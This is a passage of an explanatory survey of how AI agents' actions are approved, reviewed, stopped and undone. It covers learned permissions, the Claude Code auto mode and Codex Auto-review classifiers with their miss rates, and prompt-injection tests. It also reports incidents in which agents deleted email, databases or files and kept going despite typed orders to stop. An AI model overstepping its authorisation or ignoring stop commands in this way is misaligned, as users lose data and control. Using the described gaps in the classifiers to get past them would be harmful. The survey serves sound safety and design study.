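A real product would also have to recognise which actions count as spending, sending or deleting. The experiment avoided this problem by assigning every action to a category in advance. In a separate test, Yan had a model classify 120 tools from their names and descriptions. A "never" rule based on its answers would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. A rule about consequences is easy to understand, but a product that relies on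 a model to apply it needs other protection against serious mistakes.

### Narrower rules from a single approval

The moment of approval may be a better time to set a rule, because the user has a real action to consider. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, a system that offers several scopes in each approval prompt. If an agent tries to search a sales folder for prices, for example, the user can allow all searches in that folder without giving access to the rest of the computer. For an email, the options limit both the recipient and the folder the agent may attach files from. Conleash prompts the user again when an action goes beyond the chosen limits.

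Sixteen people tried both Conleash and a conventional prompt whose "always allow" button covered the whole tool. They gave lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the conventional prompt. People seem more willing to commit to a rule when they can see its limits, which suggests that some of Yan's participants chose "ask" because they had no better option. Conleash also let 41.9% of tool calls run under permissions already given. However, the results mainly concern how people granted permission, not how well they judged the next prompt, which is where Yan's participants allowed most of the overreach.

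Li and colleagues also replayed 50 work sessions from six developers. Of 1,435 tool calls, 291 crossed a boundary that the user's earlier permission implied. In one session, an agent that had been working on one project deleted a folder in another. Permission for the whole tool would have stopped none of the 291, while Conleash detected 278. The researchers defined the boundaries themselves, and many crossings were probably harmless, so we can't count the 278 detections as prevented accidents. Conleash would have prompted the user between five and six times per session.

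Participants also wrote 48 rules in their own words, and Conleash enforced 45 of them correctly. It could handle both "never access files outside /project/" and "only send emails to @acme.com addresses". The other three rules were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". Many people would naturally write rules this way, so a better system would ask which folders contain the photos. Conleash also couldn't express time limits such as "allow for today", which would help people who want to grant a permission only for the current job.

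### Predicting what a person would allow

Another approach is to learn people's preferences from their decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 US adults and kept the answers of 203. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided what data it could share with various tools. For each item they could choose "always share", "never share", or a one-time yes or no.

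Participants' choices depended on the subject, the tool and the sensitivity of the data. On average, they chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment data but 22.2% of financial data. Within travel, the figure was 43.9% for a calendar and 17.8% for a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans. Older people gave lasting permission less often, and people familiar with AI gave it more often. Most people were fairly consistent within a subject, and many made choices similar to those of other participants.

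Wu and colleagues used both patterns. Their system gave a language model the person's past decisions, some personal details and attitudes to privacy. It added predictions from a second model, which looked for people with similar histories.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all requests | 85.1% |
| Share of "never share" data that the system would have shared | 15.2% |
| Share of "always share" data that the system would have withheld | 14.8% |
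| Accuracy on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident | 94.4% |
| Accuracy without any past decisions | 66.9% |
| Accuracy with decisions from one to four past requests | 77.7% |

People wanted to share the data in 69% of the decisions used for this test. A program that always approved sharing would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the system without past decisions. Past decisions clearly helped, but an accuracy of 85.1% is less impressive against that baseline.

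Acting only on confident predictions would make the system safer but much less useful. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, getting about 15 wrong, and leave the other 741 to the user. Across all its predictions, the system was least accurate on some of the most sensitive data, at 59.1% for payment details and 61.9% for personal identification numbers, mostly because it withheld data that people were willing to share. That is frustrating for someone trying to buy a ticket, but usually less harmful than sharing data they wanted to keep private.

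The test also excluded one-time answers, which made up more than half of all permission decisions. It can't show whether the system would recognise that someone wants to be asked, by far the most common choice in Yan's experiment.

A privacy questionnaire doesn't seem to be a good way to learn preferences, although it would be easier. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) tested nine newer models on 1,000 people from five studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. They gave the models combinations of each person's background, experience with AI and stated attitudes, but no past decisions. The best model matched 40.4% of people's answers. This isn't directly comparable with 85.1%, because most questions had four or five possible answers instead of two. But stated attitudes alone often predicted answers less well than experience with AI, and larger models barely improved the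 results.

Past decisions seem to be much more useful. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) reports up to 87% accuracy from short written profiles based on people's earlier choices. The profiles improved accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points over a model without personal information. Users might also find a written profile easier to check and correct than a set of numerical weights.

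### Whether past approvals should become permissions

Learning from approvals can work because people are fairly consistent and a few examples improve predictions. But an approval shows what someone clicked, which may not be what they wanted. In Wu and colleagues' study, 97.0% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. When people mistakenly thought a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system trained on such answers would repeat the mistake without showing a prompt that might have led the person to notice it. An assistant trained on the 133 approvals in Yan's rules group would predict that people welcome overreach.

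*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that uses a developer's approvals, denials and corrections to learn when to ask for approval. After the developer approves changes to a minor file five times, the agent is less likely to ask about that file again, even in later sessions. Denials make it more cautious. In the paper's test, a history with at least 90% approvals also made the agent ask less often overall. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of prompts overall, so an agent like this could show many of them fewer prompts, whether or not they read the ones they approved.

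Over the same 11 file changes, Hedwig asked six times after a cautious history and four times after a permissive one. This shows that the agent responds to a developer's record, but because the histories were invented, the test can't show whether a real developer's record deserves that trust. Hedwig sensibly keeps fixed limits, such as a ban on editing certain files, separate from what it learns. It also lets developers inspect a learned preference and revoke it without losing the rest.

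Revocation matters because a system that learns from a user's answers can stop collecting them. Once it stops asking about something, the user has no further chance to refuse, so the system may never learn that they have changed their mind. Wu and colleagues point out that people's circumstances change, for example when they stop trusting a company, and that a complete system would need ways to correct predictions and withdraw permissions.

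A stricter method is to reuse a past decision only when it logically settles the new one. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who let an agent send a bank their full Social Security number to open an account. That approval also covers a later request from the same bank for part of the number for the same purpose. If the user had approved sharing only part of the number, the agent would have to ask before sharing all of it. Compared with a model that read the past decisions, this method reduced errors in recognising acceptable requests by up to 40.6%, on a measure that counts both wrongly granted and wrongly refused requests. A model still has to judge which data is more sensitive, and it can get that wrong. The method also can't detect whether the person thought carefully about the original approval.

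It is therefore better to use past approvals to suggest a rule than to create one silently. After several approved messages to the same colleague, an assistant could offer to stop asking about that colleague while still asking about new recipients, as Yan also proposes. A busy user might accept the suggestion by reflex, so the rule should be narrow and easy to find later. It should also exclude payments, identity documents and permanent deletion, where one wrong permission can do serious harm. Denials can affect the agent's behaviour sooner, as long as they make it ask again rather than block the action permanently. Misreading a denial usually means one more prompt for the user, whereas misreading an approval may let the agent keep sharing data without the user finding out.

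## Automated reviewers in place of the user

An automated reviewer judges each action when the agent proposes it, taking account of what the user has asked for in that session, whereas standing rules are set in advance for whole classes of actions. Examples of such reviewers are auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex.

### How auto mode decides

Suppose a user tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in git. Some exist only on the user's computer, while others are on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the branches on the server and proposes to delete the old ones.

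Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which may allow an action, forbid it or require a permission prompt. It then lets through actions that can do little lasting damage, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, where version control can usually restore them. According to Anthropic, all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks them.

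The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If an action is flagged, the classifier reasons through the same material before giving a final answer. Anthropic's classifier is designed to block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

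After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an unattended run, there is nobody to ask. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run at the limit, but under Anthropic's current documentation it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This keeps a few false blocks from ending an overnight job, but repeated blocks no longer stop the run.

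The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier, and it removes tool results because files and web pages may contain hidden instructions. As a result, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or invented it. Anthropic has since restored a few facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier.

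### Review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex relies more on its sandbox. Its agent can work freely inside it but needs approval to leave, for example to connect to a blocked website or edit a file in another folder. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes a separate Codex agent that answers these requests in place of the user.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
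| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Actions that would leave the sandbox or otherwise need approval |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, project instructions and most tool calls | User's messages, agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
| Repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The current turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
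| How to override a block | Mark the action for retry, or authorise it specifically in a message | Approve one retry of that exact action, which Auto-review can still refuse |

Trębacz and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Codex stopped for a person's approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. In the sample of 10,000 Codex actions described earlier, Auto-review rejected 7. The agent found a safer method after 4 of those rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

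Most of the actions in that sample ran inside the sandbox without review, so their safety depended on the sandbox's limits. A sandbox can reliably keep an agent away from the rest of the computer, but Auto-review doesn't detect damage to files the agent has permission to edit there. Claude Code users can combine auto mode with a sandbox, which prevents some mistakes that either alone would allow.

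### Published error rates

| Reviewer and date | Test set | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 0.4% false blocks |
| | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% missed |
| | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research | 7% missed, down from 12% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Real requests that OpenAI users had approved | 0.9% blocked |
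| | Synthetic overreach | 9.7% missed |
| | Synthetic prompt injection of three kinds | 0.7% missed |

The 17% figure is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

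Auto-review's 0.9% is also uncertain. The employees who approved the requests it blocked could have clicked by reflex, so some of those blocks may have been correct. It detected 99.3% of prompt injections for three serious kinds of attack, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block.

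Anthropic has changed auto mode considerably since March. Its usual classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, and it has more information about where data is going. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the changes with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reported in August that auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. In the comparison with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

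In its August announcement, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included at least one block. It didn't report how many of those blocks were mistakes or update the false-block rate.

OpenAI also updated Auto-review on 5 August, adding safer defaults for models with strong hacking skills (Vaughan, 2026, *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem*). Its documentation still directs readers to the April results, so the published error rates may no longer apply to the current product.

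### What the rates mean for 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. The table applies auto mode's March error rates, first for the quick stage alone and then for both stages together.

| | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (of 990) | 84 | 4 |
| Dangerous actions blocked (of 10) | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions missed (of 10) | 0.7 | 1.7 |

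The second stage prevents about 80 false blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. If this were all one session, the agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks at least four times without the second stage, and each time the user would go back to answering prompts. Four false blocks are much easier to tolerate, since the agent can usually find another way to continue.

Ordinary work probably involves far fewer than ten dangerous actions in 1,000. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, auto mode would still block about 4 harmless actions and 0.8 dangerous ones on average, so about five of every six blocks would be false alarms. A dangerous action would get through about once in 5,900 actions. That is rare for one person, but a large company's agents could take that many actions in a day.

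### Why the rates can't be ranked

Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreach and auto mode missed 17%, but these figures don't show that Auto-review is better. Each company chose its own test cases, and OpenAI's were synthetic while Anthropic's were real. Auto mode's miss rate varied from 5.7% to 17% between two of Anthropic's tests, so changing the test can easily affect the miss rate more than changing the product.

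Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, gave both products the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| | Reviewer on | Agent with full access and no reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

These results show very little about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The difference between the products comes mainly from the models. More attacks succeeded against Codex without its protections, which reduced successful attacks by about 69%. The sandbox may account for some of that reduction, because full access also turns off the sandbox.

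The test also left out both companies' browser protections. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model that the test didn't include, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

### Whether the user authorised this action

In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes waiting for review), and the agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of the work. Cleaning up a pull request can involve a force-push, but the user hadn't asked for one.

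The classifier makes similar errors with earlier approvals, treating permission to do something once as permission to do it again. Anthropic tried to correct these mistakes by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix made the classifier worse overall. A version that read only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but without the user's messages it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

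In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) describe AmPermBench, a test that gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out old files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the request authorised.

| What happened | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions |
|---|---|---|
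| Ran without review as a file edit in the project | 51 | 42 |
| Classifier allowed it | 64 | 47 |
| Classifier blocked it | 27 | 22 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%). More than a third of these were file edits that the classifier never reviewed. The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, so it couldn't distinguish the two in this test. It blocked authorised actions more often when the prompt described a riskier environment, which suggests that it was responding more to danger than to whether the action was authorised.

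Ji and colleagues chose difficult requests, so these figures don't estimate how often auto mode fails in everyday use. Ji and colleagues say their test covers a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. A model labelled the actions, with human checks, and people could reasonably disagree about what a vague request allows. The test also used the March version. Even so, it shows that a low average miss rate is little reassurance to someone who gives vague instructions about shared systems.

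Clear permission seems much easier to judge. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight other reviewers on actions that stayed the same while the evidence of permission changed. For example, an agent was allowed to issue a refund while an employee's authority was active, but not after the company had revoked it. Two reviewers agreed with security experts on all 160 cases. A filter designed to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, probably because they didn't look harmful.

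Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. In another test by Jing and colleagues, with 1,215 requests under formal access rules, the best reviewer wrongly approved one request. A second reviewer caught that mistake but rejected 171 valid requests that the first had allowed.

Users can reduce the ambiguity themselves if they know how to word their instructions. Under Anthropic's configuration guide, a force-push needs a specific request such as "force-push this branch", and "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise one. The approval normally covers one action. Restrictions can be less precise, and "don't push" blocks every push until the user withdraws it. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, which can delete the message containing the restriction. A restriction that must hold therefore needs a written rule.

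Someone who replies "yes, go ahead" after auto mode blocks an action may be surprised when it blocks the action again. The block notice could include a sentence that would authorise the action, such as "Force-push the branch login-fix." This would make the override easier to use, but people might copy the sentence as carelessly as they click "allow".

### When the reviewer lacks the facts

Auto mode can also misjudge a command because it can't see the command's effects, as in the earlier "make" example from *Shall We Approve?*. In the same study, Wu and colleagues compared auto mode with their own reviewer, which reads a report of a trial run. The table shows the share of tasks that ended in harm.

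| Tasks | Auto mode | Reviewer with a report of effects |
|---|---|---|
| 682 development tasks with various dangers | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool | 62.7% | 6.9% |

In one task, the user asked the agent to update a database with the command "make migrate". The command also deleted three tables, and auto mode allowed it. The other reviewer detected that the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part that updated the database.

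Both reviewers ran inside Claude Code with the same agent and reviewing model, so the difference comes mainly from the report. However, the reviewing model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, not the Claude model that auto mode normally uses, so the exact rates may differ in the real product. The researchers didn't test Auto-review because most of the harm in these tasks would have happened inside Codex's sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

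Auto mode also did poorly in a test outside programming. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers would allow actions that an agent proposed but its task didn't need. In one banking task, the agent had to update a rent payment, and the unneeded actions included sending money to a stranger. Auto mode allowed 30% of such actions, weighted by potential harm, while four research systems allowed between 8% and 13%.

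Some of those systems achieved their low figures partly by being too strict. One refused up to 39% of the actions that tasks required. The researchers couldn't measure this for auto mode, so the comparison covers only one of the two kinds of error. Anthropic designed auto mode for coding, so this test is demanding, but it becomes more relevant as Anthropic extends auto mode to other apps.

### What users can see and change

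When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code shows a notice and adds the action to a list, where the user can retry it. The reason given is usually only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Users can print the full rule with a separate command, but that is a lot to expect of someone interrupted mid-task.

A block can also mean that the reviewer failed to reach a decision. In that case, Claude Code shows a different message and doesn't add the action to the list. The distinction matters because rewording a request won't fix a technical fault. In one of Jing and colleagues' tests, a small model that had to answer in a detailed format gave no usable decision in at least 117 of 160 cases. Counting only blocked actions would have made it look very cautious.

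A list of blocked actions can't show which actions the reviewer approved by mistake. Codex saves transcripts of Auto-review's sessions on the user's computer, so a careful user can look for these mistakes afterwards.

Many false blocks come from missing information about a workplace. At first, auto mode trusts only the project folder and the online repositories already linked to it, so it may block an upload to the company's own storage. Users can describe other trusted places in ordinary sentences or have Claude Code draft the descriptions from the project and recent commands. They must accept or discard the whole draft, but they can edit the saved settings afterwards.

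Users can also change some of the rules. They can lift some blocks with an exception or a specific request, but others, such as the built-in rule against sending private data outside, apply whatever the user writes. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices, where an agent tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

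A user who adds a rule to a list in these settings must also include "$defaults", or the new rule replaces every built-in rule in that list. Someone trying to strengthen the protection against data leaks could accidentally remove it. The settings would be safer if they kept the built-in rules unless the user deleted them one by one.

An employee's exception can override some of the organisation's rules for the classifier. Administrators can prevent employees from overriding a limit by putting it in the separate list of forbidden actions, which Claude Code checks first.

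### From option to default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an option on Team plans that an administrator had to enable, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Auto mode is now the default on every plan in recent versions of Claude Code, except for organisations that use its settings for US health-privacy law. In late October Anthropic also began making it the default in most other Claude apps.

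Anthropic's evidence for the change included the flagged sessions described earlier, in which serious unrequested harm was less common with auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale, for example deleting records from a live database. The gap appeared at every level of severity, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff of 7. However, users chose their own mode, which might explain some of the gap.

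Evidence from OpenAI is consistent with this. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when people ran Codex with full access and with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review. The reports can't show which of the two would have prevented the deletions.

The developer Vonk (2026) pointed out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also reaches people who have never considered the risk. He had chosen to turn on auto mode in June, knowing what it did, whereas a new user sees one notice with a link to the documentation, which warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. After that, a session may seem safe because no prompts appear. Nobody appears to have measured whether auto mode makes people overconfident, but the security messages in *Are You Sure?* had that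 effect on some participants.

Outsiders also have limited ways to check the reviewer. Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source code, as Sharma and colleagues note, although users can print its rules. OpenAI publishes both the code and the policy for Auto-review, which makes it easier to inspect. But people who read the whole policy still can't be sure how a model will apply it to a particular request.

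People who carefully read every prompt may lose protection under the new default, as Anthropic acknowledged in March. They can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut or make it their permanent setting. They can also keep auto mode and write "ask" rules for a few actions they want to judge themselves, such as publishing code. This should leave few enough prompts to read properly, but the rules cover only actions the user thought of in advance.

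## Watching, stopping and undoing an agent's work

An automated reviewer will let some harmful actions through, and users who no longer see prompts may learn of those actions only from their results. While an agent is running, users can watch it, interrupt it or take over the task, and afterwards they can try to reverse what it did.

### Twelve kinds of failure

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents from 2016 to 2026 into 12 failure modes. Its broad definition of an agent includes chatbots, voice assistants and a car's driving system. A person took part in each step in 453 of the incidents, while the agent worked on its own between check-ins in the other 242. The last two columns count the incidents of each kind, and an incident can appear in more than one row.

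| Failure mode | What happened | Person involved at each step | Agent on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | People didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it was acting | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | They couldn't tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | They couldn't see what the agent was doing, had done or would do next | 19 | 19 |
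| Insufficient control | They couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent did more, or reached further, than the user had asked | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Nobody noticed an error before it affected later steps or other people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People saw the problem too late to prevent its effect | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | They tried to stop the agent or bring in a person, without success | 25 | 17 |
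| No effective repair | They couldn't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Behavioural drift | The agent gradually departed from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | Old permissions carried over into new activities | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People came to rely on the agent for support or judgment | 49 | 5 |

The two columns differ most for "no timely intervention", which applied to 22% of the incidents where the agent worked on its own and 1% of the others. People can usually check an answer before they act on it, whereas an agent may act before anyone has read its output. The counts don't show how common each failure is in ordinary use, because the databases over-represent severe cases and miss problems that people caught privately. The incidents with more independent agents are also mostly recent, so the table partly compares newer products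 with older ones.

All 12 modes appear in both columns, and Wang and colleagues conclude that giving an agent less autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than preventing it. Incident reports can't establish that, because agents with less autonomy might still fail much less often.

### Progress displays, logs and taking over

A progress display helps only if it shows the important step in time for someone to stop it. One user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Displays also need to show what the agent will do next. In another incident, an attacker gave instructions to an automated trading agent through its dashboard, and nobody noticed the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

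Logs mostly help after an incident, when someone has to work out what to restore and whom to warn. At a financial services firm, someone tricked an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records with a request that looked like routine administration, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

People who take over from an agent need to know the state of its work, but they are less likely to know it after the agent has performed well for a long time. Wang and colleagues include the case of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his fatal trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and he had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during that time, despite 13 warnings. People supervising an office agent can develop the same habit of not looking, although the work is much less dangerous than driving.

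### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, an agent began clearing the inbox of Summer Yue, who, according to Fortune (2026), directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta. Yue was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and giving it instructions through a chat app.

She had told the agent to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). She later summarised this instruction as "confirm before acting". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

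Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens the earlier text of a long session, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture in a format that loses detail.

Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what was going on. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one labelled "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's programs there. She later wrote to the agent that she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host", in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

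The agent replied that it remembered Yue's rule and had violated it. This seems to contradict her explanation, but she had just repeated the rule in her question, so the reply is poor evidence of whether the rule was in the model's context when the deletions began.

The number of emails permanently lost is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but the agent's own message describes hundreds of emails as trashed or archived. Archived email still exists, and many email services keep trashed messages for a while, so Yue may have been able to recover some of them.

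### A request to stop and an enforced stop

Yue's messages seem to have failed because OpenClaw passed them to the model as conversation, so stopping depended on the model interpreting them as orders and obeying. An enforced stop doesn't depend on the model, because separate software recognises the command and ends the run.

OpenClaw already had an enforced stop. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* quotes a reply telling Yue that the single word "stop" would have ended the current task, and that she should repeat it if more tasks were queued. She had never sent "stop" by itself. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that also recognised "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", with or without exclamation marks.

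| How the user stops the agent | What has to work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Types an ordinary sentence | The model must read it, understand it and obey | The agent may carry on, as Yue's did |
| Sends a recognised stop phrase | The user must know the phrase, and software must end the run | Queued tasks or background programs may continue |
| Ends the program on the computer | The user must be able to reach the computer | The agent may leave work half finished |

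OpenClaw's documentation now lists 20 English stop phrases, including all three that Yue typed. A phrase works only if it is the whole message. This prevents some false stops, since a user who writes "stop including newsletters in the summary" doesn't want to end the task. But "stop deleting my email" isn't on the list, so the model would presumably receive it as ordinary conversation.

Few people will remember a list of commands in a panic. An always-visible stop button would be easier to use, and the software should confirm when the agent has stopped. Exact commands are better suited to less urgent actions. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes a few words that run a fixed action instead of starting a normal turn, such as one that restarts a stuck session.

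Typed restrictions have the same weakness as typed requests to stop. A company founder repeatedly told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, but it deleted the company's live database. Among the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent ignored an instruction in 38, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of a long session. A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it still can't follow an instruction that has dropped out of the session.

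Users also need ways to restrict an agent without shutting it down. Yue might have wanted hers to stop deleting email but keep making suggestions, which neither a stop phrase nor ending the program allows. Wang and colleagues found few such controls in the incidents they studied. For example, when Figma's design tool repeatedly copied Apple's Weather app, the company turned off the whole feature.

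Even an enforced stop is useless if the damage is done before anyone can use it. A coding agent in Cursor deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Yue had at least three minutes, so a working stop could have saved some of her email.

### Whether more interruptions mean closer watching

Yue noticed the problem while it was happening, but it's unclear how many users watch their agents so closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

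Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic argues that the two trends together indicate "some form of active monitoring", in which experienced users stop approving each step but intervene when something goes wrong.

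Another explanation is that interruptions replace denials. With manual approval, a user who dislikes an action can refuse it while the agent waits, but in an automatic session the user has to interrupt the agent. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people paid less attention overall.

This switch probably explains only part of why experienced users interrupt more. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that manual and automatic sessions contain equal numbers of turns and that people's habits within each kind of session never change. For a move from 20% to 40% automatic sessions to raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns, people would have to interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in automatic ones. A gap that large seems unlikely.

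One of those reasons may be that users with many sessions are different people from those with few. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was a very heavy user. Such users may have more demanding projects, or may have interrupted the agent more from the start.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to give Claude missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code. Anthropic's list of five common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done that. Claude classified the reasons, and the list doesn't separate new users from experienced ones.

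The corrections suggest that some users follow the work closely enough to spot mistakes. But even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and the data don't show whether they were watching. The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favourably, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less correction, or people may have supervised it less. The study therefore gives some evidence that users actively monitor the agent's work, but almost none that they would catch a harmful action in time.

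### Keeping an agent's changes provisional

If nobody stops an agent in time, the user needs a way to reverse its actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 290 reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026, and 105 of them involved weaknesses in user review.

Agents overwrote or otherwise changed files in 44% of the 207 reports that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. They deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Where the reports showed whether and when the user noticed, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Noticing quickly often didn't help, because many of the losses were permanent.

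Version control can restore many files, but programs such as git track only selected files inside a project. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached files outside the project. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

The researchers built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes provisional. A filesystem is the part of a computer's software that stores and retrieves files, so it can detect what a command does to them, however harmless the command looks. Suppose an agent builds a program that contains a malicious component:

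1. The agent runs the build without an approval prompt. YoloFS saves every change separately and leaves the original files alone. If the build deletes a file, the file disappears from the agent's view but stays on the disk.
2. The malicious component tries to read a key that lets the user log in to other computers. YoloFS pauses it, names the file and asks the user. The user can refuse once or create a lasting rule for that file. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses.
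3. When the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of changed files and blocked attempts. The list includes an unexpected change to the user's settings.
4. The agent returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different component. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version in case going back was a mistake.
5. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes, then applies them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't apply its own changes or alter the permissions.

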